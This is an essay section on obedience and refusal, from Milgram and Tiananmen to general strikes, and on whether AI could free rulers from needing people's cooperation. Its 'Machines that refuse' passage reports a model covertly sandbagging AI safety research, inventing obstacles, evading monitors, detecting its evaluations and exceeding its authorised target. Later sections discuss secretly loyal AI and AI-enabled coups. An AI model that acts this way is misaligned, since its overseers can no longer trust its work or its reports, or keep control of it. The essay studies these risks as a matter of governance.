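Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, ran the best-known experiments on obedience in 1961 and 1962. He told volunteers that they were "teachers" in a study of learning and had them give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Psychiatrists who read the plan underestimated by a factor of 500 how many people would go to the 450-volt maximum.

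Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants, of whom 44% went to the maximum. The rate varied greatly from version to version:

| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Standard: the learner cries out from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two other "teachers" urge the participant to go on | 29 of 40 |
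| Another "teacher" gives the shocks while the participant reads out the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give opposite instructions | 4 of 20 |
| The learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |

When two peers rebelled, the share of participants who refused rose from 38% to 90%. Refusal can therefore spread, which makes the multiplication behind the 0.92 unreliable. Suppose refusal spreads so that half of the people refuse on one occasion in ten and nobody refuses on the other nine. The average refusal rate is still 0.05, but the chance that anyone refuses on a given occasion is only 10%. When refusal does occur, it involves about 30 of the 60 people in the earlier example, far more than the ruler can replace.

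The exact percentages are not very reliable, because each version had only 20 or 40 participants, many of them doubted that the shocks were real, and recordings show that the experimenter often pressed people harder than his script allowed. The differences between versions are more informative, although Haslam and colleagues caution that disbelief may also have varied from version to version.

People also differ in how readily they refuse. In a more recent experiment, reported in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025), all 53 officer cadets refused at least one order to give someone a shock. About two-thirds refused in at least 10% of trials, a somewhat smaller share than among civilians, and six cadets refused in over 90%. A ruler would want to identify those six and avoid them. However, refusing in a laboratory carries almost no penalty, whereas refusing a real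 order can end a career.

### The general who would not lead

On 18 May 1989, while students occupied Tiananmen Square, General Xu Qinxian left a Beijing hospital where he was recovering from a kidney stone and went to regional military headquarters. His superiors ordered him to send about 15,000 armed troops from his 38th Group Army into the city, and he refused. For decades, people outside the army knew little more than that, until a six-hour video of his secret court martial appeared online, as The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025) describes.

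Xu told the judges he had argued for a political solution and said that the national legislature could also discuss the matter. He had warned that, unlike in combat, good and bad people, soldiers and civilians would all be mixed together. In the translated transcript, Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), he says that the unit should carry out the order but that "as an individual, I was unwilling to participate". He passed the order on to the army's political commissar by telephone.

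Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, uses the video to show that fellow officers talked Xu into leading the troops the next day. By then Yang Shangkun, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, had decided to remove him. The 38th Group Army joined the May advance without Xu, and residents stalled it. The army returned in June under a new commander and shot bystanders as well as people who resisted. Soldiers killed hundreds of people in the crackdown, and by some estimates thousands. Xu served five years in prison and later told a Hong Kong newspaper that he had no regrets.

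So Xu's refusal did not keep his army out of Beijing or prevent the killing, but it did worry the leadership. The students heard about it at once, leaflets in the square called him a hero, and his refusal distracted commanders who were trying to deal with the protests. Seven retired generals had also written a letter calling for a peaceful solution, so some of his colleagues might have shared his doubts. Wu Renhua, a historian who took part in the protests, suggests that the leadership may have summoned generals one at a time to stop them from discussing such doubts with each other. A general who met his superiors alone was in much the same position as a participant in the standard version of Milgram's experiment, who saw no one else refuse.

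### The prosecutors who resigned

American prosecutors who refused an order in February 2025 risked their careers but not prison. A grand jury had charged New York's mayor, Eric Adams, with bribery, fraud and soliciting foreign campaign contributions. On 10 February Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, told Danielle Sassoon, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, to drop the charges while leaving the government free to bring them again. Bove wrote in his memo that he had not assessed the evidence. One of his reasons was that the prosecution kept the mayor from helping with immigration enforcement.

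In *Resignation Letter of Danielle Sassoon* (2025), Sassoon told the attorney general that she could not make Bove's arguments to a court in good faith. She said Mayor Adams had improperly offered help on immigration in return for dismissal of his case. Adams denied any such deal. The next day, Bove accepted her resignation, put two of the prosecutors on the case on leave and transferred it to the Justice Department in Washington. Five lawyers there resigned rather than take it on, and then Hagan Scotten, one of the Manhattan prosecutors, resigned too. Sassoon had clerked for the conservative Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia, and Scotten for Chief Justice John Roberts, so partisan hostility to the administration is unlikely to explain their resignations.

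Bove then gave the department's remaining anti-corruption lawyers an hour to decide who would file the motion. Ed Sullivan, a veteran prosecutor, volunteered, reportedly to protect his colleagues' jobs and their other cases. Georgetown Law's *It Was Never Going to Be Me* (2025) points out that the motion presents its factual claims as Bove's conclusions, so Sullivan did not vouch for them himself. The government filed the motion four days after the first order.

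This was much easier for the government than finding 50 willing people, because it needed only one or two signatures. Even if each lawyer in an office of 20 independently had a 0.9 probability of refusing, the probability that all 20 would refuse would be only 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12.

The resignations could not save the prosecution because, as Judge Ho (2025) explained in *United States of America v. Eric Adams*, a court can't force the Justice Department to prosecute anyone. But he dismissed the charges permanently, so the government could no longer pressure the mayor by threatening to revive them, and wrote that "everything here smacks of a bargain". His opinion quotes Sassoon's letter at length. The letter probably helped him see what was wrong with the government's reasons, but he might have reached the same result without it, since Bove's memo set out those reasons and the government did not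 oppose Adams's request for a permanent dismissal.

Sassoon and her colleagues achieved something Xu could not, because an independent judge still had to approve the motion and the public could read their reasons for refusing. In Beijing, Xu's refusal stayed inside a command structure that could replace him overnight and try him in secret.

### Orders that nobody may obey

Lawyers have long tried to settle in advance when a soldier must refuse. From 1872, Germany's military penal code punished subordinates who carried out orders they knew to be criminal, and that rule was still in force in 1942. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal rejected superior orders as a defence, though it could take them into account in sentencing. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, adopted in 1998, a person who commits a war crime under orders escapes responsibility only if they had a legal duty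 to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The statute treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful.

An order is manifestly illegal if an ordinary person would see that it is illegal without consulting a lawyer. An Israeli military court wrote in 1958 that a black flag flies over such an order. The case arose from Kafr Qasim, where border police in 1956 shot dead nearly 50 Arab villagers who were coming home from work, unaware that a curfew had begun. Commanders in several neighbouring villages had received the same order but let latecomers through. Their separate decisions saved people in those villages but could not protect anyone in Kafr Qasim.

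American military law is similar, as six members of Congress reminded service members in a video in November 2025. Soldiers must presume that an order is lawful, and they disobey at their own risk, but the presumption does not cover an order that plainly directs them to commit a crime. Lieutenant William Calley claimed that he was following orders when his platoon killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968, but a court-martial convicted him of murder.

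When an order's legality is in doubt, the law pushes soldiers towards obedience. A soldier who refuses a lawful order can go to prison, while one who obeys an unlawful order usually has a defence unless he knew it was unlawful or that was obvious. Many attempts to seize power involve orders of this doubtful kind. An order to shoot prisoners is obviously criminal, but an order to guard the doors of a parliament during a declared emergency may not look criminal, particularly to a private who has heard only his sergeant's account of it.

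Xu cited a political version of this rule at his trial. Communist Party principles from 1980 required members to carry out decisions they disagreed with, except in extreme emergencies where doing so would immediately cause serious consequences. The court convicted him anyway. A duty to refuse protects the person who refuses only if the court that applies it is independent of the ruler.

### Machines that refuse

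Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) warned that fully autonomous weapons would let dictators attack their own people "without fear their troops would turn on them", because robots lack the compassion that can restrain human soldiers. Supporters of such weapons replied that robots also lack the fear and anger that lead soldiers to harm civilians. Both sides assumed that the machine would do whatever its controllers intended, which is no longer a safe assumption about the most capable AI models.

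OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some AI safety research without admitting it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as research to make models more capable. The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI accepts that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right.

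South Korean soldiers helped save the National Assembly by carrying out their orders slowly, so covert foot-dragging can serve a good cause. But it is much harder to control than a refusal like Sassoon's, because she gave reasons that other people could judge. Astra gave no reasons for holding back research that was meant to make AI safer, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed what it was doing.

An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference between the two kinds of task. The gap in Astra grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for some outputs over others, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Every copy of Astra had the same reluctance, whereas a group of human researchers would not all acquire it at once. A behaviour can also disappear from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a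 difficult or impossible task would exceed its instructions. Without production safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. A developer could likewise remove a model's willingness to refuse an abusive order, on purpose or by accident.

There is still a serious case that a well-trained model would refuse more reliably than people do. At least 80% of the men in Trapp's firing squads kept shooting, and most of Milgram's participants in the standard version went to the end. Much of what kept them going, such as the wish not to let comrades down, has no clear counterpart in a model. The pressure put on a person summoned alone from a hospital bed would not work on a model either. Developers can test a model on thousands of invented orders before anyone relies on it, while armies learn which of their generals will refuse only when the order is given. A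 model that refused 99% of manifestly criminal orders would do better than the 50 people in the opening example. Its advantage would be larger against an abuse that needs only a few people, since if five people each have a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one of them will refuse is only 23%.

Those rehearsals are less reassuring if the model can detect them. According to the AI news site Transformer, Astra often detects when someone is evaluating it, and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that this made its tests of the model somewhat useless. A model that refuses every criminal order during testing might still obey one when a ministry uses it.

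A model may also fail to recognise an abusive order. Milgram's participants were most obedient when they read out questions and left the shocks to someone else. A ministry could divide an abuse among copies of a model, with one matching names to addresses, another planning bus routes and a third drafting letters. Clerks can miss the purpose of such work too, but they have a chance to work it out because they meet at lunch and see the buses leave. Each copy has only the information its users give it, unless someone has connected it to other sources.

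An official with private access to a model can also try 200 versions of an order in an afternoon to find one that the model will accept. Nobody could have done this with General Xu and the martial law order. If the model rejects 99% of wordings and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87. The official can then give the successful wording to every copy in the country. A developer that saw the attempts could block the account or retrain the model. If the ministry ran the model on its own computers, the developer might never find out.

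## Why rulers need many people to cooperate

Major Trapp could do without the few men who stepped out at Józefów, and China's leaders could do without General Xu, but neither could have carried on if everyone had refused. Rulers depend on people to guard prisoners, collect taxes, run trains and pay the troops, and political thinkers have argued for centuries that a tyranny would end if enough of these people stopped. If AI systems could do the same jobs, rulers might no longer need so many people to obey.

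### Obedience as the source of power

Étienne de La Boétie, a French law student who later became a judge, wrote the classic version of the argument in about 1552. In his essay, titled *Anti-Dictator* in one English translation, he asks how a million people can suffer under a single man with only two eyes and two hands. He answers that they lend the tyrant their own. He argues that they don't have to attack the tyrant, who would fall like a huge statue without its pedestal if they stopped supporting him.

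The last part of *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* explains why people rarely stop cooperating with a tyrant. Five or six favourites share his profits. Six hundred people profit under them, and the six hundred give six thousand more provinces to govern and public money to manage. Eventually almost as many people gain from the tyranny as would prefer freedom. So the tyrant needs many people to cooperate, but not everybody, and he can buy their cooperation.

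David Hume put more weight on belief in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He argued that the governed always have more force than the few who govern them, so rulers must depend on opinion. An emperor might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". Hume also saw that fear alone can't explain obedience. One man can't do much harm by himself, so people who fear a tyrant must believe that others will carry out his orders. If everyone doubted this at once, they would have little reason to fear him.

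The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of non-violent resistance on these ideas. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp, 1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who help, their skills, their habits and beliefs about obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation, including the last, because police officers and soldiers have to carry out the punishments. Sharp thought that people could seldom withdraw their cooperation effectively without organisations of their own, such as churches, unions and town councils. A ruler who has destroyed these can deal with opponents one at a time.

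Brian Martin, a social scientist sympathetic to Sharp, objected in 1989 that dividing society into a ruler and subjects leaves out much of what keeps people at work. In a bureaucracy, nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates. Workers differ in pay, skill, sex and ethnicity, and many benefit from a system that also exploits them. Martin added that people's ability to withhold support depends partly on technology, since a community that can feed and shelter itself can resist more easily. Technology can also help rulers, because a government whose power stations and tax offices need few staff can withstand a longer strike.

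### Why refusals have to spread

In the earlier arithmetic, five independent checks gave good protection because any one that held could stop the ruler. Inside a large institution, one refusal is rarely enough. Suppose a ruler needs 60 of a ministry's 100 clerks to carry out a purge, so at least 41 must refuse to prevent it. If each clerk refuses with probability 0.1 and they decide independently, the chance that at least 41 refuse is practically zero. The purge is likely to fail only if refusal spreads among the clerks, as it did in Milgram's experiment when two peers rebelled.

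It is dangerous for people to act alike when a single check could stop a ruler, but useful when many people must refuse together. It is probably best for people to have separate reasons to refuse, so that no single lie or bribe wins them all over, and to be able to see others refuse and join them. This is hard to arrange because the contacts through which clerks hear about a refusal can also spread the ruler's propaganda, as the German clubs did for the Nazi party.

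Whether refusal spreads to everyone or stops at once may depend on very small differences between groups. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person will. His example is a crowd that might riot, but he also applies the model to strikes. In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 acts alone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

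Now replace the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person acts, but nobody is willing to join a single other person, and it ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, yet the number of people acting has fallen from 100 to one. In general,

share acting next = F(share acting now)

where F(x) is the share of people whose thresholds are x or lower. Spreading stops when the two shares are equal. An observer who saw one person protest while 99 watched would probably conclude that the 99 were content, and would be wrong.

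Real people are less predictable than this, and that helps participation spread. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated groups of 100 people whose thresholds averaged 25 and varied around that figure. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. When each person had a small chance of acting out of character, averaging about 3%, all the groups eventually reached full participation, because someone always joined early and brought the number of participants up to the next person's threshold. Outcomes in groups of ten remained unpredictable. The simulations leave out punishment, though, and a real ruler could dismiss the early joiners before others followed them.

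Kuran (1989) also argued, in *Sparks and prairie fires*, that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, so everyone underestimates how many others agree with them. A government that looks secure can then lose its support after a minor event makes the opposition seem slightly bigger. The article appeared shortly before the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell. In Leipzig, about 70,000 people marched on 9 October 1989, and the East German security forces held back. Within two weeks the crowds were several times larger.

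An AI-staffed ministry would behave very differently in this threshold model, because copies of one AI would all have much the same threshold. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which everyone would act as soon as one other person did, but nobody goes first. A hundred copies with that threshold would wait indefinitely, while a hundred with a threshold of zero would all refuse at once. Copies also can't follow one another's example unless someone has connected them, and a ministry planning a purge would have good reason to keep them separate.

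### What happened when people stopped cooperating

The best-known evidence on mass refusal comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. The non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to the number of participants. The average non-violent campaign had about 200,000, four times as many as the average violent one, and large crowds are more likely to include soldiers' relatives and neighbours. They estimated that the largest non-violent campaigns had about a 60% chance of producing defections among the security forces, compared with less than 10% for the smallest.

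Campaigns succeeded more often when soldiers defected, but this may be partly because soldiers defect when they can see that the government is about to fall, as Helmke's Argentine judges did. The data include only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants, so they probably miss many peaceful movements that a government crushed early. In 2020 the political scientist Alexei Anisin argued that the dataset omits relevant cases and counts some campaigns as non-violent even though crowds rioted or threw stones. Non-violent campaigns have also become less successful. By Chenoweth's count in 2020, fewer than 34% of those since 2010 had succeeded, compared with only 8% of violent ones.

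Chenoweth also found that no campaign in the original data failed once 3.5% of the population took an active part, but later identified two exceptions. One was Bahrain, where a very large share of the population protested against the monarchy in 2011. Most of the protesters were Shia Muslims. The monarchy had kept Shia out of most jobs in the security forces and recruited Sunni Muslims from abroad, and Saudi troops helped it. It also drew most of its income from oil. As a result, the government needed little of the cooperation that the protesters could withdraw.

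### The Kapp Putsch

In March 1920 German officials and workers brought down a government four days after it seized power. The elected government had ordered a brigade of right-wing volunteers to disband. Instead the brigade marched into Berlin early on 13 March, and Wolfgang Kapp, a senior official from East Prussia, declared himself chancellor. Most army commanders refused to fight the rebels, and the ministers fled.

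The socialist trade unions, under Carl Legien, called a general strike, and the names of the president and other Social Democrats in the government appeared on an appeal for one. Federations of office workers and civil servants joined, and around 12 million people stopped work. By Monday Berlin had no trams and very little electricity, gas or news. Senior officials in the ministries would not take Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not pay out money on his signature. On 17 March Kapp gave up.

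Historians disagree about how much the strike contributed to Kapp's defeat. The conspirators had also prepared badly, many officials had refused to cooperate before the strike took full effect, and the conspirators were losing support in the army and police. Some officials did side with Kapp, including the Social Democratic governor of East Prussia. Kapp's armed men controlled the capital, but he couldn't govern because he lacked the people who kept the ministries and the city running.

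Legien's unions could act because the government didn't control them. Their members financed them through dues and elected their leaders, so Kapp could neither cut off their income nor appoint a more cooperative leader. But the unions were not independent of every other check. They had close ties to the Social Democrats, and the two tended to survive or fail together.

Dues and elections were not enough either. When the national government removed Prussia's elected government in July 1932, the unions still had both, but they and the Social Democrats decided against a general strike. More than five million Germans were out of work, and a striker could expect to lose his job to one of them. In May 1933 Hitler's government occupied the unions' offices, seized their money and replaced them with a Labour Front that could not strike.

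A general strike is also hard to control. The strike of 1920 turned into an armed workers' uprising in the Ruhr. The restored government sent in the army, which had just declined to defend that government, and more than 1,000 people died.

### Thousands of desks

Officials can also resist without striking. They can ask for clarification, send a proposal back to the lawyers, or apply a rule in its mildest form. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers effectively make public policy, because they have too many cases, too little time and rules too general to settle every case. Their shortcuts and habits become the policy that people experience. Officials have this discretion whether or not they want to resist, and those who do can use it without announcing it.

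In September 1972 President Nixon's lawyer gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax service, a list of several hundred people and asked him to investigate them. They were supporters and staff of George McGovern, Nixon's opponent in that year's election. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked it in his safe. His refusal worked because the White House needed tax inspectors and could reach them only through him.

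Large policies involve many more people. For *The Diffuse Executive*, Bernstein and Rodríguez (2023) interviewed 39 current and former officials from 11 American federal agencies. The officials usually understood the president's general values but seldom knew what he wanted on a specific question, and they thought he often had no view. Dozens of people at every level typically worked on a policy, including lawyers who changed proposals that went beyond the law. Appointees often pursued their own projects. The main exception was Barack Obama's health insurance law, where the White House closely supervised the rules. Even then, it mostly controlled the timetable and tested the agency's reasons instead of dictating the content.

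The interviews show how many people have a chance to object, but not how many would obstruct an abuse. Officials may also exaggerate their importance. In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), John Brehm and Scott Gates found that American public employees mostly work hard and rarely sabotage policy, largely because they believe in the job. Their diligence is good for ordinary government, but it is less reassuring if a ruler can persuade officials that a purge is part of the job.

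### A state that no longer needs its people

If rulers have had to respect people partly because they needed them, people may lose influence as AI takes over their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this argument about the economy, culture and the state. For the state, it has four steps:

1. States serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour and soldiers. Elections are only the visible part of this influence.
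2. AI could generate much of the tax revenue and do much of the work of officials, judges, police and soldiers.
3. Governments will want this, because it saves money, increases their control and helps them compete with other states.
4. A state that needs its citizens less has less reason to serve them, and they have less power to make it do so.

People might keep the vote and still lose most of their influence, even if nobody planned it or staged a coup. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that the economy, culture and the state would keep one another in check, because the same incentives to replace people apply to all three and could weaken them together. A remedy in one system can also weaken another. If governments supported people who had lost their jobs to AI, for example, those people would depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them.

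As evidence for the first and last steps, Kulveit and colleagues say that states that live on oil instead of taxes tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Researchers disagree about how strong this pattern is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian, while Michael Ross argues that it has done so since the 1970s. Norway stayed democratic after oil made it rich, but it was already a democracy before it found oil. That may be a reason to establish people's rights while the state still needs those people.

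Needing people doesn't always make rulers treat them better. When labour was scarce in early modern Eastern Europe, landowners responded by tying peasants to the land. Dependence gives people leverage only if they can leave or refuse together. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states which relied on people have committed terrible crimes, but they argue that such states eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An AI-run state might be able to neglect those needs without collapsing.

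The second step is the least certain, because "the state no longer needs people" could mean several things. People still have to build data centres, repair power lines and make chips, at least until robots can do it. These workers could strike too, and a few of them might have more leverage than Legien's millions. But a small group is also easier for a ruler to buy off or watch.

### Forces and staff loyal to one leader

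Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster route. Like La Boétie, they start from the observation that even dictators rely on others, which spreads power through society. Their other two premises are that advanced AI could fully replace soldiers, officials and other workers, and that leaders could have these systems made loyal to them personally. If so, a small group could seize power without winning anyone over, keep the economy running through a general strike, and afterwards discard even its own supporters, the counterparts of La Boétie's six favourites and their six thousand clients.

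The third premise needs the most defence. Forethought accepts that AI systems won't be slavishly loyal by default, and that governments and the public will want them to follow the law. But in one of its scenarios, a head of state argues during an arms race that military robots must obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Even if nobody intended a coup when the robots were built, the head of state could later abuse this ambiguity by giving them an illegal order. A developer could prevent this with a clear rule about which comes first, though a leader with enough authority could press the developer to leave the question unsettled.

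Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all this would require AI far more capable than the systems of the time, including robots that could replace human soldiers. Kapp's failure suggests that part of the risk could arrive earlier, because he had soldiers but lacked officials. A ruler in his position today could use AI models to draft decrees, answer letters and process payments without the ministries' usual staff. He would still have trouble if the central bank refused his instructions, and AI models could not have driven Berlin's trams. But a strike by office workers alone would be much less effective.

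A ruler would also have to trust the machines. Human soldiers can disobey, but a supplier can't give them all a hidden instruction, as it might with machines. Forethought itself warns that someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties. A cautious ruler might therefore keep some human soldiers, or buy machines from more than one supplier, much as many rulers have divided their human forces.

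### A president's preferences in every decision

Alan Rozenshtein, an American law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, thinks a president could gain much more control over the existing government without replacing anyone. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) starts from the claim that practical limits have restrained presidents more than legal ones. A president can't supervise nearly three million employees, and officials may delay orders, misread them or never hear of them. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen".

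An AI model could learn a president's preferences from speeches, orders and social media posts, and staff could correct it by showing the president a sample of its decisions. Officials would have to check every memo and proposal against the model, which would produce a presidential opinion even on matters the president had never thought about, such as the labelling of organic food. Similar tools could search officials' messages for signs of dissent. Rozenshtein concludes that the president could control the whole executive branch in practice, and that the friction presidents complain about may help prevent tyranny.

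In a threshold model, the monitoring could matter more than the advice. Kuran's argument depends on people hiding their views from the government as well as from each other. If a model read all of a ministry's messages, the ruler would learn how many people objected while each of them still thought they were alone. He could also transfer the one or two clerks most likely to refuse first, and Granovetter's example shows how much difference a single person can make.

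Rozenshtein gives an early example. In 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) asked federal employees to choose between new working conditions and resignation, and Rozenshtein says DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort the replies. He was less definite in a later conversation, saying he didn't know how far the effort had got.

That conversation was with Jack Goldsmith, another law professor and former Justice Department official, who doubted in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that a president's preferences are stable enough to copy. After American forces struck a suspected drug-smuggling boat twice in September 2025, Trump said he would not have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein thought Trump would have ordered it. If two experts can't tell what a president wanted in a case he has publicly discussed, a model may do no better.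 Many presidential preferences also form only while officials work on a policy, according to Bernstein and Rodríguez's interviews. A model asked for a preference the president hasn't formed would have to make one up, which would give a lot of power to whoever trained it.

Goldsmith also doubted that the government was competent enough to build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein replied that the model would only have to follow the president somewhat better than today's officials do, and that even 10% more presidential power would matter. He thinks some parts would be easy, since the government could already have a model score every asylum application and adjust it to reject or accept nearly everyone.

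In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, expects the larger change at the top. DiNapoli imagines a single model in the Oval Office that draws on information from every department and advises the president directly. This would weaken a different kind of dependence, the president's reliance on officials for information. Officials influence presidents partly by deciding what to tell them, and a president with such a model could bypass an agency that gave unwelcome advice. A model that flattered its user could also leave the president badly misinformed. The president would still need people to carry out decisions, unless he had Rozenshtein's model as well. DiNapoli notes some legal limits, including privacy rights, rules on keeping presidential records, and decisions that only the president may make.

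### When officials obstruct an elected government

Goldsmith also asked whether stronger presidential control would necessarily be bad, since voters choose the president but not the civil service. If the model also followed the law, he saw no reason to call the result a dictatorship. Officials have frustrated elected governments. The German republic that survived the Kapp putsch, for example, kept the empire's judges, who convicted only one of the putsch's leaders.

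Rozenshtein answers that people should imagine a president from the other party with the same power, and that the balance between president, Congress and civil service may express the public's wishes better than one person can. Bernstein and Rodríguez similarly argue that a president who has just won an election can't represent everyone on every question. Because many officials shape a policy, the people it affects have many ways to influence it between elections. This is a good argument for keeping officials who listen to the public, but a weaker one for letting those officials ignore a lawful decision after they have been heard.

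Covert resistance is the hardest kind to defend, since an official can deliberately lose the file for a lawful pension increase as easily as the one for a purge. Yet secrecy may be the only safe way to resist, because a ruler who knows which clerk objected can replace her. An AI model that carried out every order promptly would end this obstruction, whether the order was for a pension increase or a purge.

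## Insider knowledge and leaks

An official who can't stop a purge can still tell someone about it. In the earlier example, 41 of a ministry's 100 clerks had to refuse before a purge failed, but a single clerk with a copy of the plan could expose it alone. An abuse that needs many people has many possible witnesses, including colleagues who take no part but see the files. Exposure rarely ends an abuse by itself, but courts, legislatures and newspapers have to know about it before they can act.

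### How long a secret lasts

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, worked out how the chance of exposure depends on the number of insiders. He wanted to show that a hoax such as a faked moon landing would involve too many people to stay secret. Suppose N people know a secret, and each has a probability p of giving it away in any one year, deliberately or by accident. The probability that it comes out within t years is

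L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

The inner bracketed term, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is the probability that at least one insider leaks in a given year. The formula treats it as a constant yearly rate of exposure over t years.

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting internet users' data on a vast scale. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service watched Black men in Alabama suffer from syphilis without treating them. Frederic Whitehurst, a scientist at the FBI, exposed unsound forensic tests that had helped convict innocent people. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved for p:

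| Secret | People counted as insiders | Years until exposure | Yearly leak rate per insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensic tests | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

He used the lowest rate, which is the most favourable to people keeping a secret. With 10,000 insiders, the probability that somebody leaks in a given year is about 0.040, so the probability of exposure within ten years is

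1 − e^(−10 × 0.040) ≈ 0.33

With 100 insiders, it is only about 0.4%. At the FBI rate, it would be over 99.9% with 10,000 insiders and 21% with 100.

The original article also covered secrets whose insiders gradually die or leave. L is the chance that a secret has been exposed at any time up to a given date, so it cannot fall as time passes, but the article's formula for these cases made it eventually fall. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced that formula and left the results for a constant number of insiders unchanged.

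### Problems with the leak rate

Grimes's leak rate is based on three secrets that all came out, and nobody can count the secrets that stayed hidden. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) makes this objection, among others. If only one in ten programmes like the NSA's came out within six years, the leak rate would be about a seventh of Grimes's figure, and the ten-year risk of a leak among 10,000 insiders would fall from 33% to about 6%.

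The head counts are also doubtful, and they push the estimate the other way. The 30,000 people in the NSA case were the agency's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. If only 300 knew, each was about 100 times as likely to leak as Grimes calculated, and a secret with 100 insiders would have the 33% risk that he gives to one with 10,000. He chose high counts to keep the leak rate low. But he also counted all 411,000 people who worked on the American space programme as insiders to a faked moon landing, which makes that secret look harder to keep than it might have been.

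The formula also assumes that insiders decide independently, but people in a secret agency go through the same vetting and see what happens to colleagues who talk. Suppose fear silences everybody in half of all such agencies. Even at the high FBI rate, the ten-year risk for 10,000 insiders would then be about 50% instead of more than 99.9%. Managers can also divide the work so that few people understand it. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, the link between the American military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who described how planners did this to limit the damage from any one leak.

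A single leak does not always expose a secret, though Grimes assumes it does. Without proof, the public has to choose between an official denial and one person's word. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, said in 2006 that it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm. Little changed until Snowden produced documents in 2013. Before Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, a group of Black professionals had sent an editorial about it to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, but nothing came of it.

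Exposure can also come too late. The Tuskegee study lasted 40 years. Grimes counts only the last 25, arguing that the study became unethical once doctors had penicillin and withheld it, but Hagen points out that the researchers deceived the men from the start. A coup needs to stay secret for much less time. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, the chance that any of 10,000 insiders gives a plan away in a given week is less than one in 1,000. In South Korea, the special forces commander gave testimony that helped convict Yoon, but only after the troops had gone home.

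Hagen still accepts that a secret with more insiders is more likely to come out, other things being equal. The formula is useful for comparing large groups with small ones, but it can't predict when any particular secret will come out.

### Who reveals wrongdoing

Better evidence on who speaks up comes from business. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had started the exposure, which was not always the person who became famous for it. They credit the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* with exposing the energy company Enron, for example, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called its whistleblower. In 152 cases, the fraud came out through someone other than the company's board or management:

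| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
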